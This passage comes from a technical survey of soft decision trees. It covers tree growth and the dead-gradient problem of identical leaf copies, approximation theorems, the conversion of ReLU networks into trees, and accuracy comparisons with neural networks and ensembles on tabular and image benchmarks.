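Ranking leaves by total loss favours those that receive many examples. A leaf with the equivalent of 1,000 examples and an average loss of 0.2 is split before one with 50 examples and an average loss of 2. The ranking is a guess at where a split will help most, since a leaf may have a high loss simply because its examples are impossible to separate.

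In their experiments, Bertsimas and colleagues started from full trees and added between 8 and 32 leaves. On the small colour photographs, adding 8 leaves raised the accuracy of a convolutional tree of depth 4 from 58.1% to 60.8%. On photographs of clothing, a grown tree with dense gates and fewer than 200 leaves beat a full tree with 1,024. On handwritten digits, where the full trees were already above 97%, growth made almost no difference. Growing a tree also gives it extra training, so the new leaves may not account for all of the improvement.

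For predicting deaths in intensive care, a depth-4 tree with 8 added leaves had an average AUC of 72.6%, against 73.3% for full depth-8 trees trained with the same penalty on spread-out routing. Many readers would still consider this a good trade, since the grown tree has 24 leaves instead of 256. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the grown tree can outperform some trees of depth 8, but the full trees it beat, which averaged 71.6%, were trained without the penalty.

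Trees have also been grown and pruned during training in reinforcement learning. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026), in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, trained trees that output a short sequence of planned actions, so that users can see them in advance. Longer sequences require more parameters, so the algorithm deepens or prunes the tree according to the complexity of the policy. This reduced tree size by up to 50%.

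### A new level that cannot learn

One way to deepen a trained soft tree is to replace every leaf with a gate whose weights are all zero and give both new leaves a copy of the old leaf's distribution. The gate splits every input evenly, so the deeper tree computes exactly what the shallower one did. Training can continue from there, but *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (Temel, 2026) proves that the new level will never learn anything.

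Suppose leaf ℓ becomes a gate that sends a share p to the right, where the new leaf has distribution Q_R, and 1 − p to the left, where it has Q_L. This part of the tree contributes

o = P(ℓ | x) · [p · Q_R + (1 − p) · Q_L]

to the averaged output. The effect of changing p is

∂o/∂p = P(ℓ | x) · (Q_R − Q_L)

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The gate's weights can affect the loss L only through p, so by the chain rule their gradient is exactly zero for every input.

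The gate could still start learning later if the two leaves drifted apart. Their gradients are

∂L/∂Q_R = p · P(ℓ | x) · ∂L/∂o and ∂L/∂Q_L = (1 − p) · P(ℓ | x) · ∂L/∂o

With p = 0.5 these are equal, so both leaves receive the same update and remain identical. The gate receives no update and stays at 0.5. By induction, the same holds at every later step, so the two leaves keep learning as if they were still one leaf.

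Leaf 1 of the depth-2 example has a path probability of 0.396 and gives A a probability of 0.9. After a split into two identical copies, it contributes 0.396 × 0.9 = 0.356 to A whatever the gate's value. If the right copy gave 0.95 and the left one 0.85, the contribution would still be 0.356 with the gate at 0.5, but it would rise to 0.360 with the gate at 0.6. Gradient descent can then adjust the gate because changing its value changes the output.

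Temel points out that momentum, adaptive step sizes and weight decay cannot help, because the first two only rescale a zero gradient and weight decay shrinks two equal leaves equally. The balance penalty cannot help either, because it is already at its minimum when a gate splits every input evenly. The leaf-by-leaf loss used by Frosst and Hinton has the same problem as the averaged one, because two identical leaves have the same loss, so shifting probability between them does not change the total.

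### What does the dead level cost?

Temel measured the damage by comparing trees grown from depth 1 to depth 4, one level at a time, with trees that had depth 4 from the start. On 13 datasets with two classes, exact copying made almost no difference on average (−0.2 percentage points). On 7 datasets with 4 to 11 classes, it lowered performance by 40.2 points on average and by at least 20 on each.

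The proof explains this pattern. A tree that starts with two leaves always behaves like a two-leaf tree. That is usually enough for two classes, although exact copying lowered the score by 7.1 points on phoneme, a two-class dataset of speech sounds. With ten classes, a two-leaf tree does very badly, though it can give more than two answers by blending its leaves. If one leaf assigns three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other assigns them 0, 0.4 and 0.6, an even blend makes the middle class the most probable. Such blending probably explains how the frozen tree reached 36.9% on Digits, a set of small images of the ten digits, where a tree limited to two answers could be right only about 20% of the time.

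Adding random noise to the new leaves' distributions solves the problem by making the copies slightly different. On Digits, this raised accuracy from 36.9% to 92.1%, close to the 92.5% of the tree with a fixed depth of 4. Changing the amount of noise tenfold moved accuracy by no more than about half a point. Temel also tried using the current errors to choose the direction in which to push the two leaves apart, but this improved on random noise by only 0.2 points on average over 24 datasets.

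The older algorithm of İrsoy and colleagues avoids this problem because its two leaves start with the different values that a hard split gives them. Budding trees have a similar problem, since the gradient of a bud's gate is proportional to the difference between the outputs of the bud's children.

### Size against accuracy

Temel also tested growing the tree one leaf at a time, always splitting the leaf with the largest expected error. (Temel attributes this rule to İrsoy and colleagues, but their algorithm tries every leaf in turn. The rule is closer to DeepTree's.) The first version of the code gave both new leaves the same uniform distribution, which discarded what the old leaf had learned and left the gate without a gradient. The corrected version copies the old leaf's distribution to both new leaves and makes the copies slightly different.

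The comparison used eight datasets, each with at least four classes. The complete trees had depth 6 and 63 splits, and the grown trees were limited to that depth. The table shows five of the datasets, with the copies pushed apart in the direction of the errors.

| Dataset | Classes | Complete tree, 63 splits | Grown tree | Splits in the grown tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 96.7% | 92.7% | 10.5 |
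| Pendigits | 10 | 98.9% | 95.4% | 15.9 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 16.1 |
| Segment | 7 | 96.1% | 95.2% | 21.9 |
| Texture | 11 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 15.5 |

Across all eight, the grown trees were on average 2.3 points less accurate than complete trees and used 23% as many splits. Growing them required holding back a tenth of the training data to determine when to stop. Complete trees trained on the remaining 90% were still 2.1 points more accurate than the grown trees, so little of the gap comes from the missing data.

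The largest loss is on Digits. With 10.5 splits, the average tree has 11.5 leaves for ten digits, which leaves little room for different ways of writing the same digit. The uncorrected code reached only 70.3% on Digits, but its results varied so much between runs that Temel's test found no significant difference from the corrected version (p = 0.106). The test found a significant difference on only one of the eight datasets. The main support for the correction is therefore the proof and the average result, which improved from 8.3 to 2.3 points behind the complete tree.

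Simpler tests at the nodes can produce a larger tree. In another experiment, Temel let each node choose among a test on one feature, a weighted sum and a nonlinear test, and allowed a more complex test only if it was significantly better. On a breast cancer dataset, the average tree grew from 4.7 nodes to 7.0 and accuracy fell from 97.1% to 95.8%. A weaker test separates the examples less cleanly, so the tree needs more nodes below it to separate them further.

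Temel also grew small neural networks on Digits by adding hidden units to a single layer. They reached 94.9% accuracy with an average of 7.5 units. With 64 pixels and ten classes, such a network has about 570 parameters, while the grown tree has about 800 and was less accurate. Any advantage the tree has for a reader must therefore come from its structure rather than from having fewer parameters.

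These measurements come from a single implementation and datasets of at most 5,000 examples and 72 features. Temel did not tune the settings separately for each method. The proof doesn't depend on any of this, but the 2.3 points and the 23% could be quite different on larger problems.

### What does a smaller tree save the reader?

An explanation of the whole model shrinks in proportion to the number of splits. On Digits, each gate has 65 parameters, so reducing the splits from 63 to 10.5 cuts the gate parameters from 4,095 to about 680. Because Temel's trees average over their leaves, an exact explanation of one prediction shrinks by the same amount.

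A tree that follows a single path saves less, and the saving depends on the tree's shape. Suppose ten classes are equally common and each needs one leaf. Nine gates are enough, and they can form either a balanced tree or a chain in which each gate separates one class from the rest.

| Tree | Gates in the tree | Average gates on a path | Most gates on a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, depth 6 | 63 | 6 | 6 |
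| Balanced, ten leaves | 9 | 3.4 | 4 |
| Chain, ten leaves | 9 | 5.4 | 9 |

The chain has 86% fewer gates than the complete tree, but its average path is only 10% shorter and its longest path is 50% longer. The depth limit prevented Temel's trees from becoming this lopsided. A path in the grown Digits tree has at most six gates, the same as in the complete tree. If the grown tree were balanced, each path would have three or four.

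Path length also doesn't measure the size of each step. One of the adaptive neural trees for handwritten digits has 100,596 parameters, and the average path uses 84,935 of them, so a reader who follows one path can skip only about 16%. In a smaller tree from the same study, the average path uses 7,956 of 39,670 parameters, or 20%.

A lopsided tree can still give most people short explanations. If 90% of inputs belong to the class the chain separates first, and the other nine classes are equally common, the average path has 1.5 gates. The longest paths lead to rare classes, so people with unusual cases, who may have the most reason to ask for an explanation, get the longest explanations.

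## What can trees and networks represent, and at what size?

Growth and pruning determine how large a tree becomes in training, but the size it needs depends on the function it has to approximate. Soft trees and neural networks are both universal approximators, which means that with enough gates or hidden units they can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The number of gates a tree needs can be very different from the number of hidden units a network needs for the same function.

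### Boxes and sharp gates

Suppose there are p features, each between 0 and 1, and the target function f never changes by more than L per unit of distance. A hard tree with univariate splits can cut each feature's range into k equal parts, which gives kᵖ boxes, and store the value of f at the centre of each box. No point is more than √p/(2k) from the centre of its box, so the error is at most L√p/(2k). Keeping the error within ε therefore takes about

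(L√p / 2ε)ᵖ leaves

For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, after rounding k up to a whole number, the construction uses:

| Features | Parts per feature | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.1 trillion |

A soft tree with the same tests and very sharp gates has almost the same error. For most inputs, it assigns nearly all the probability to the box containing the input. For an input close to an edge, it also assigns some to the neighbouring boxes, but their centres are about as close to the input, so the average is still accurate.

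Some functions need far fewer leaves than this, but some simple functions still need many. One example is the sum of ten features divided by √10, which has a slope of exactly 1. Within one box, this function varies by the sum of the box's side lengths divided by √10. Keeping the error within 0.1 requires the side lengths to add up to at most 0.632, so the box's volume is at most 0.0632¹⁰. A hard univariate tree therefore needs at least 977 billion leaves. An oblique tree needs only 16, because the function depends on a single weighted sum, as parity did. A neural network can compute the function exactly with one hidden unit.

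### Adding and multiplying trees

A different proof, which does not rely on sharp gates, shows that averaged soft trees are universal approximators. Nguyen, Lloyd-Jones and McLachlan (2016) use it in *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models* for models in which a single softmax divides each input among all the experts. They prove that for any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set, and any ε > 0, the average output of some such model is within ε of the function everywhere on the set. Experts that return constants are enough.

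Their proof relies on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of continuous functions on a compact set can approximate every continuous function there if it meets these conditions:

- It contains the constant function 1.
- For any two different points, some member takes different values at them.
- Multiplying a member by a number, or adding or multiplying two members, gives another member.

Averaged soft trees with a number at each leaf meet all of these conditions. A single leaf can hold the constant 1, and a single gate with leaves 0 and 1 can distinguish any two points. To add trees S and T, replace each leaf of S with a copy of T and add the old leaf's value to every leaf value in the copy. The path probabilities of S sum to 1, so the new tree's output is S(x) + T(x). Multiplying the leaf values instead of adding them gives S(x) · T(x). *Distributional Adaptive Soft Regression Trees*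 (2022) had left the general question of universal approximation to future research.

The construction also shows why a single tree can become so large. Adding two 16-leaf trees gives a tree with 256 leaves, while adding two networks with 16 hidden units each gives a network with 32 hidden units. For the ten-feature sum, ten 16-leaf trees, one per feature, achieve an error below 0.1. Merging them into one tree by this method produces 16¹⁰ leaves, or 1.1 trillion. An ensemble can therefore be much smaller than any single univariate tree of the same accuracy, though an explanation then has to cover several trees.

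For the greedy path, Consolo, Amaldi and Manno (2025), in *Soft regression trees*, prove that for any compact set X, any continuous function g on X and any ε > 0, there is a tree with constant leaves whose output f satisfies

sup |f(x) − g(x)| < ε, taken over all x in X

This theorem does not give the tree's size. But a soft tree that follows its greedy path computes the same function as a hard oblique tree, so the box estimate applies to the soft tree too.

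### How quickly does the error fall?

With constant leaves, the box construction has an error proportional to m^(−1/p) for m leaves and p features. Linear leaves do better on smooth targets. Jiang and Tanner (1999), in *Hierarchical Mixtures-of-Experts for Generalized Linear Models*, prove that hierarchical mixtures of m experts can approximate a target with bounded second derivatives at a rate of O(m^(−2/p)), and that binary splits are enough to achieve this. The experts are linear functions, optionally passed through a fixed curve such as an exponential, and the target has the same outer curve. The rate applies to the error averaged over the inputs, not to the largest error.

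With ten features, halving the error takes about 1,024 times as many constant leaves, but only 32 times as many linear ones. Each linear leaf holds 11 numbers instead of one, so it takes longer to read.

The main condition in Jiang and Tanner (2013), *Hierarchical Mixtures-of-Experts for Exponential Family Regression Models with Generalized Linear Mean Functions*, is that the gates can approximate functions that are 1 inside a cell and 0 outside it, for partitions with smaller and smaller cells. This is a formal version of the argument about boxes and sharp gates.

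The faster rate comes from the linear leaves and does not require soft gates. *Hinge Regression Trees and HRT-Boost* (2026) proves that hard oblique trees with linear leaves approximate twice continuously differentiable functions with error O(δ²), where δ is the cell diameter. In a regular grid, δ is proportional to m^(−1/p), which gives the same rate.

### What soft gates add and take away

Soft gates help when the leaves hold constants, because the blending between leaves can follow a curve. *Bayesian Regression Tree Ensembles that Adapt to Smoothness and Sparsity* (2017) proves this for sums of small soft trees. Let d be the number of features that affect the target, α its smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives it has) and τ the bandwidth of the gates, which plays the role of temperature. For any ε > 0, at most

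C · τ^(−d) · logᵈ(1/ε) trees

with at most 2d branches each can achieve an error of at most

D · R · (τ^α + ε · τ^(−d))

where C and D are constants and R limits the size of the function and its derivatives. Choosing ε = τ^(d+α) makes the whole error proportional to τ^α. With one feature and α = 2, doubling the number of trees reduces this bound to about a quarter, apart from the logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of steps in a hard tree only halves its error on a straight line, although a straight line is as smooth as a function can be. This is why the soft tree that İrsoy and colleagues fitted to a sine wave needed far fewer leaves than the hard one.

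The drawback is that no region belongs to a single leaf. A bank could describe a leaf of a hard credit tree as "applicants who already have a loan", but each leaf of an averaged soft tree with sigmoid gates has some influence on every applicant's result.

### Eleven leaves or 1,024 regions

Adding a gate to a tree replaces one leaf with two, so a tree with m gates has m + 1 leaves. If the tree is hard, its gates divide the inputs into at most m + 1 regions.

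A layer of m hidden units can divide the inputs much more finely. The most common kind of unit, a ReLU (rectified linear unit), outputs max(0, w·x + b). It is off on one side of a flat boundary and on on the other. The boundary crosses the whole input space, so it cuts every region in its way, while a gate deep in a hard tree cuts only the region that reaches it. By a standard result in geometry, the largest number of regions that m such boundaries can create in p dimensions is

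R(m, p) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, p)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m boundaries. For ten gates or ten units, the formula gives:

| Features | Regions in a hard oblique tree | Regions in a layer of ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 56 |
| 5 | 11 | 638 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

With one feature, a tree and a network with the same number of parameters can have the same number of regions. With ten features and one output, both models have 121 parameters, but the network can have a different linear function in each of 1,024 regions, while the tree has only 11 constants. The network's linear functions are not independent, because each is the sum of the units that are on, plus a constant, whereas the tree's constants can take any values. The number of regions therefore measures how finely a model can divide the input space, but not everything it can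 represent.

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) builds oblique trees whose branches share parameters, and shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves implicitly. Conversely, *Programming by Rewards* (2020) shows that a three-layer network can compute any hard tree exactly, with one first-layer neuron for each gate. This requires neurons with discontinuous activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

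### Following several paths at once

İrsoy and Alpaydın attribute the limited number of regions to the local representation mentioned earlier, in which a tree can give more weight to one child only by giving less to the other. *Dropout Regularization in Hierarchical Mixture of Experts* (2018) similarly compares a hierarchical mixture of experts to a network with one hidden layer, where the hidden units depend on one another through the tree.

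The distributed trees of İrsoy and Alpaydın remove this dependence by giving each child its own gate. Leaving aside nodes that are partly leaves, the output of a node is

y(x) = g(x) · y_left(x) + h(x) · y_right(x)

where g and h are sigmoid gates with separate weights. Setting h(x) = 1 − g(x) gives an ordinary soft tree. With sharp gates, a distributed tree can select any combination of its L leaves, so there are 2ᴸ possibilities instead of L. For eight leaves, that is 256 instead of 8.

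All 256 combinations can occur only if there are enough features. A distributed tree with eight leaves has seven internal nodes and 14 gates. With two features, 14 lines cut the plane into at most 106 regions, so at most 106 combinations can occur.

On ten regression datasets, distributed trees were significantly more accurate than budding trees on five and less accurate on one. But they are harder to follow, because an input that goes left may also go right, so an exact explanation has to include every active path. Some of the hierarchy remains, since a gate near zero still switches off the whole subtree below it.

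### Why is a sharp edge expensive for a network?

One advantage of hard trees is that their output can jump from one value to another. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, measures how large the weights must be to do this, using the Radon total variation. For a given function, this is the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared weights, excluding the constants, among networks that represent the function with a single hidden layer of ReLU units of any width.

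For a function of one feature that is flat at both ends, the Radon total variation is the total change in slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of ε has a slope of 1/ε, so the slope changes by 1/ε at the bottom and again at the top. The total is 2/ε, which is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the ramp approaches a step.

Kumar proves that the same happens with any number of features. A hard univariate tree that returns 1 inside some set of boxes and 0 elsewhere has infinite Radon total variation, so a shallow ReLU network with any fixed limit on its total weight can neither represent the tree exactly nor approximate its values arbitrarily well. Deep ReLU networks can't represent the tree exactly either, because they are also continuous, but they can produce steep slopes with less total weight. Slopes multiply from layer to layer,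 so ten layers that each double the slope produce a slope of 1,024.

Smoothing the tree does not always help:

- **Ramps.** Replacing each test with a ramp gives a finite value for one feature, but generally an infinite one when the tests involve two or more features. Kumar's argument for this has a gap. It applies a result about piecewise linear functions, but the product of two ramps is not linear where their sloping parts overlap.
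- **Sigmoids.** A single sigmoid gate has a finite value, but the product of two or more sigmoid gates on different features has an infinite one. Such a product is the path probability of a leaf in a soft tree.
- **Gaussian blurring.** Averaging the hard tree's output over nearby points, with weights from a bell curve of width σ, gives a finite value.

The result for sigmoids depends on matching the soft tree over the entire unbounded input space, but real data usually occupy a bounded region. Because a path probability is smooth, we can leave it unchanged in that region and let it fade smoothly to zero further out, which makes the Radon total variation finite. This does not work for a hard tree whose jumps lie among the data.

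For Gaussian blurring with d features, the bound is

C · √d · (√2 · e / σ)ᵈ · V

where V is the total volume of the boxes and C is at most 1.2. With σ = 0.1 and V = 1, the bound is about 2,500 for two features and 2.7 × 10¹⁶ for ten. These are upper limits, so the true values could be much lower.

It is easier for a network to match only a tree's decisions than to match its output. Kumar constructs a score that is exactly 1 inside a box and falls off smoothly outside it, at a rate set by a parameter λ. The score has finite Radon total variation, and the rule "positive if the score is at least 1" recovers the box exactly. The rule is fragile, because an approximation that gave 0.999 inside the box would classify those points as negative. Bringing the score itself closer to the tree's output also raises the bound on its Radon total variation. For evenly spread data, the average difference between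 the two shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, but the bound grows like λᵈ, where d is the number of features. With five features, halving the difference therefore raises the bound about 32-fold.

Kumar also trained shallow networks to recognise a box in five dimensions. As their width increased from 8 to 256 units, the total weight rose from 24.1 to 374.8. A hard tree can describe the same box exactly with ten tests.

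### Turning a network into a tree

Any feed-forward ReLU network can also be rewritten as a hard tree that gives exactly the same outputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this, and *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) explains the conversion step by step.

The method works because a ReLU unit is linear once it is known to be on or off. Consider a second-layer unit that receives u₁h₁(x) + u₂h₂(x) + c from two first-layer units. If the first is on and the second is off, this becomes

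u₁(w₁·x + b₁) + c

which is a weighted sum of the original features. The tree therefore tests whether each first-layer unit is on, then uses the answers to write each second-layer unit as an oblique test on x, and so on. By the end of a path, it is known which units are on, and the leaf holds the one linear function that the network applies to those inputs.

Aytekin converted a small network trained to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its four hidden units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero, and the conversion works in the same way. The full tree had 16 leaves, but only five remained after the removal of those that no input could reach:

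| Range of x | Output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This tree is easy to read and shows two faults in the network. The pieces are not symmetric about zero, so the network did not learn that x and −x have the same square. The last piece continues as a straight line, so the output at x = 5 is 14.5 instead of 25.

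Trees for larger networks quickly become unmanageable. The depth of the unpruned tree equals the number of hidden units, and each level doubles the number of leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units gives 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. By the region formula, at most 184 billion of these are reachable with ten input features, but all 2⁶⁴ can be reachable with 64 or more. Aytekin suggests also removing leaves that no training example reaches, but the smaller tree then no longer matches the network on every input.

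A finite tree can only approximate a network that uses a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid. Such a function has no finite set of linear pieces, so an exact conversion would need infinitely many branches for each unit. Aytekin's claim that the conversion works for any activation function therefore holds for smooth functions only if the tree can be infinite.

Software has made the conversion more practical for small networks. affinitree, an open-source library, extracts trees from networks and removes paths that no input can follow. Its sample network for handwritten digits has only 15 hidden units and takes seven numbers summarising each image rather than the pixels, but the tree could still have up to 32,768 leaves before pruning. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed a faster method that also covers convolutional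 and recurrent networks. They acknowledge that it may not scale to image tasks and that the resulting trees may be too complex to understand, so they use the trees to calculate how much each feature matters.

Even a single path through the equivalent tree can contain more numbers than the original network. A network with 784 input pixels, one layer of 64 ReLU units and ten outputs has 50,890 parameters. A full path through its equivalent tree has 64 oblique tests with 785 numbers each, and the leaf has ten linear functions of the same size, for a total of 58,090 numbers. The path explains one prediction completely and exactly, but it is no easier to read than the whole network, so a model is not readable just because it is a tree.

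## How accurate are soft trees beside neural networks?

Rewriting a network as an equivalent tree preserves its accuracy, but the tree is usually too large to read. Distillation, which Frosst and Hinton used in 2017, limits the tree to a chosen size but loses some accuracy.

### The 2017 experiments

Frosst and Hinton trained each tree in two ways. They either used the true labels as targets or distilled a neural network into the tree, using targets that combined the true labels with the network's predicted probabilities. In both cases, they took the tree's prediction from its most probable leaf.

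| Task | Tree depth | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of a Connect Four game | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Capital letters, from numerical measurements | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

The digit network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the teacher for the letters was an ensemble of networks. On the 10,000 test digits, the tree trained without distillation made 555 mistakes, the distilled tree made 324, and the network made 79. Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between tree and teacher on digits, but only about a sixth on letters.

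For Connect Four, Frosst and Hinton compared their soft trees with earlier trees that other researchers had trained by gradient descent. The earlier trees reached 76.50% accuracy at depth 8 and 77.45% at depth 20. The soft tree was more accurate than both, even without a teacher.

### Why does a teacher help?

A soft target gives a probability for every class, instead of only the correct class as a true label does. For a badly written 3, a network might assign a probability of 0.8 to 3 and 0.19 to 8. The tree can learn from these probabilities that the image lies near the border between the two classes.

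The effect on a leaf is easy to calculate. With the leaf-by-leaf loss and fixed gates, the best leaf distribution is the average target of the training examples, weighted by how much of each example reaches the leaf:

Q(k | ℓ) = Σ P(ℓ | x) · T(k | x) / Σ P(ℓ | x), summed over the training examples x

Suppose 20 ambiguous images reach a leaf, and each has a 10% chance of being an 8. With true labels, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the 20 is an 8, in which case the leaf learns that 8s never occur there. If the teacher instead gives each image a 0.1 probability of being an 8, the leaf learns exactly 0.1.

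The lower gates and leaves of a soft tree learn from few examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if the routing is even, each of the 128 gates on the lowest level has the equivalent of 469 images from which to learn its 785 parameters. Frosst and Hinton give this as the reason soft trees start to overfit with fewer parameters than networks do. In a network, every hidden unit can learn from every image. Training the tree on a teacher network's probabilities gives the lower gates and leaves some of what the teacher learned from the whole training set.

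### Why did the gap stay open?

Distillation improves the targets but does not add images, so the lowest gates still have little training data. Frosst and Hinton suggest that the network could also label new images, real or generated, to provide more.

Part of the gap came from the training method. Panda and colleagues used DTSemNet to train hard oblique trees without a teacher, yet these trees beat the distilled soft trees by 1.4 points on Connect Four and 8.2 on letters, and were only 0.6 points behind on digits. Their tree for letters had one more level than Frosst and Hinton's, and the two studies may have divided the data differently, but a difference of eight points is large. A tree of about this size can evidently do much better on letters than the 2017 results suggested.

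Panda and colleagues also report accuracy on the training data, which helps to separate two explanations for the gap that remains:

| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.78% | 96.16% |
| Letters | 95.04% | 89.19% |
| Connect Four | 85.86% | 82.03% |

On digits and letters, the trees fit the training data well but lose accuracy on new examples, which supports Frosst and Hinton's point about overfitting. Trees that were simply too small would do badly on the training data too. On Connect Four, the tree misclassifies 14% of its training examples, so its size or its training must also be limiting its accuracy.

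### Single trees on tables

Single trees do better on tables, where each column usually has its own meaning, such as age or blood pressure, than on images. Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, tested soft trees of depth 3, which have seven gates, on seven clinical datasets. The average AUC was 0.87 for the soft tree, 0.83 for a hard tree, 0.88 for logistic regression, 0.89 for a random forest (an average over many trees) and 0.87 for XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The hard tree and the trees in both ensembles also had a maximum depth of 3.

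In Shamir's tests, logistic regression equalled or beat a seven-gate soft tree on six of seven datasets, which makes the tree's results less impressive than Shamir's description of them as state of the art. The exception was thyroid disease, where the soft tree's AUC was 0.98 and logistic regression's was 0.96. Logistic regression is itself a soft tree with a single gate, because if one leaf always predicts "yes" and the other always "no", the averaged output is σ(w·x + b). On simulated data with up to a million examples, the soft tree beat logistic regression in most set-ups and was about level with XGBoost, so extra gates can help on some data. Shamir did not compare the soft tree with a neural network.

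Marton compared several ways of training a single hard tree that tests one feature at a time. GradTree, which uses gradient descent, scored best on 13 of 22 two-class datasets, while the standard method, CART, scored best on 6. GradTree also overfitted less. Its scores were 0.051 higher on the training data than on the test data, compared with 0.183 for CART. On datasets with more than two classes, CART did better overall.

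Marton switched the soft-binning trees of Yang and colleagues to hard routing for prediction. These trees were less accurate than GradTree on seven of the nine two-class datasets small enough for them to handle. They were also far larger, averaging 887 nodes to GradTree's 54.

### What do ensembles add?

Marton then combined gradient-trained trees into an ensemble called GRANDE and tested it on 19 harder datasets. The table gives the average macro F1 score with default settings. This score runs from 0 to 1 and weights every class equally.

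| Model | Kind | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GradTree | One hard tree | 0.725 |
| CART | One hard tree | 0.749 |
| Random forest | Ensemble of hard trees | 0.762 |
| NODE | Ensemble of soft trees | 0.766 |
| XGBoost | Ensemble of hard trees | 0.788 |
| CatBoost | Ensemble of hard trees | 0.793 |
| GRANDE | Ensemble of hard trees | 0.793 |

Every ensemble beats both single trees on average. Combining trees helps more when they are trained with gradients. GRANDE scores 0.068 higher than GradTree, while a random forest scores only 0.013 higher than CART. After Marton tuned the settings, GRANDE had the best score on 10 of the 19 datasets.

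The price is the single readable path. *End-to-end Feature Selection Approach for Learning Skinny Trees* writes the output of an ensemble of m soft trees as a sum:

f(x) = f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᵐ(x)

Even if each tree followed only one path, an explanation would have to include the paths of all m trees and show how their outputs add up. GRANDE also gives each tree a weight that depends on the input, so the explanation has to include those weights too. When every method could use only a quarter of the features, the skinny ensembles' AUC was on average 3.1% higher than XGBoost's, but this is little evidence of how accurate a single soft tree can be.

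### Current networks on tables

Marton cites surveys published between 2022 and 2024 as evidence that tree ensembles still beat deep learning on tabular data. One proposed reason is that the target often changes abruptly at some value of a feature, and a hard univariate split represents such a change more easily than a network does. Soft oblique trees give up some of this advantage, which may be one reason NODE scores below XGBoost, CatBoost and GRANDE in the table above.

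More recent results favour networks. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 small and medium-sized tables. Neural networks designed for tables, such as TabM and RealMLP, matched or outperformed boosted trees, as did pretrained networks on small datasets.

*Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) compares single hard trees with neural networks on the 17 TabArena datasets that have at most 2,500 examples. Conventional methods built some of the trees, and the language model GPT-5 built others by testing splits, pruning branches and checking the results on validation data. The networks were TabM, an ensemble, and TabPFN v2, a model pretrained on other tables.

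On the eight tasks with two classes, GPT-5's trees had an average AUC of 0.793 and tuned CART trees 0.778, compared with 0.839 for XGBoost, 0.843 for TabM and 0.844 for TabPFN. Results differed widely between datasets. The next table shows six of the 17 datasets, with the best result from any single-tree method on each. Choosing the best tree after seeing the results slightly overstates the trees' accuracy.

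| Dataset | Measure | Best single tree | TabM | TabPFN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | AUC, higher is better | 0.774 | 0.723 | 0.742 |
| Fitness | AUC, higher is better | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.824 |
| Marketing | AUC, higher is better | 0.820 | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| Hazelnut | AUC, higher is better | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Insurance | Error, lower is better | 4,410 | 4,586 | 4,717 |
| Airfoil | Error, lower is better | 2.96 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

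A single tree matches or beats both networks on Blood, Fitness and Insurance, although the difference on Insurance could be due to chance. On Airfoil its error is nearly three times as large, probably because the target varies smoothly with the measurements and a hard tree can only approximate it in steps. A soft tree might do much better there, but Yakushev and colleagues did not test one.

### Images

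Bertsimas and colleagues measured how the accuracy of a single soft tree changes with its size. Each soft-tree figure in the table is an average over five full trees.

| Model | Digits, dense gates | Clothing, convolutional gates | Colour photographs, convolutional gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, 16 leaves | 97.64% | 90.40% | 58.05% |
| Soft tree, 64 leaves | 98.15% | 91.59% | 64.56% |
| Soft tree, 256 leaves | 98.27% | 91.69% | 66.93% |
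| Soft tree, 1,024 leaves | 98.34% | 91.81% | 67.74% |
| XGBoost | 97.74% | 90.81% | 55.41% |
| Best network cited | 99.87% | 96.91% | 99.5% |

Using 64 times as many leaves raises the tree's accuracy by only 0.7 points on digits. On the photographs it adds nearly ten points, but the tree is still more than 30 points behind the network. The comparison is slightly unfair because the network was pretrained, but pretraining is unlikely to explain so large a gap. On clothing, most of the networks that Bertsimas and colleagues cite reach between 92% and 94%, and their own best tree reaches 92.21%, at the low end of that range.

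The soft trees also beat XGBoost on most of these tasks, even though XGBoost combines many trees. On digits, a soft tree with only 16 leaves and no teacher reaches 97.64%, compared with 96.76% for the distilled 2017 tree with 256 leaves. However, the newer tree's predictions need a much longer explanation. Each of its leaves holds a linear function of all 784 pixels, and its output averages over every leaf, so an exact explanation of one prediction has to include 15 gates and 16 linear leaves, or 137,375 numbers. That is about 22 times as many as the 6,290 on the path to the most probable leaf in the 2017 tree.

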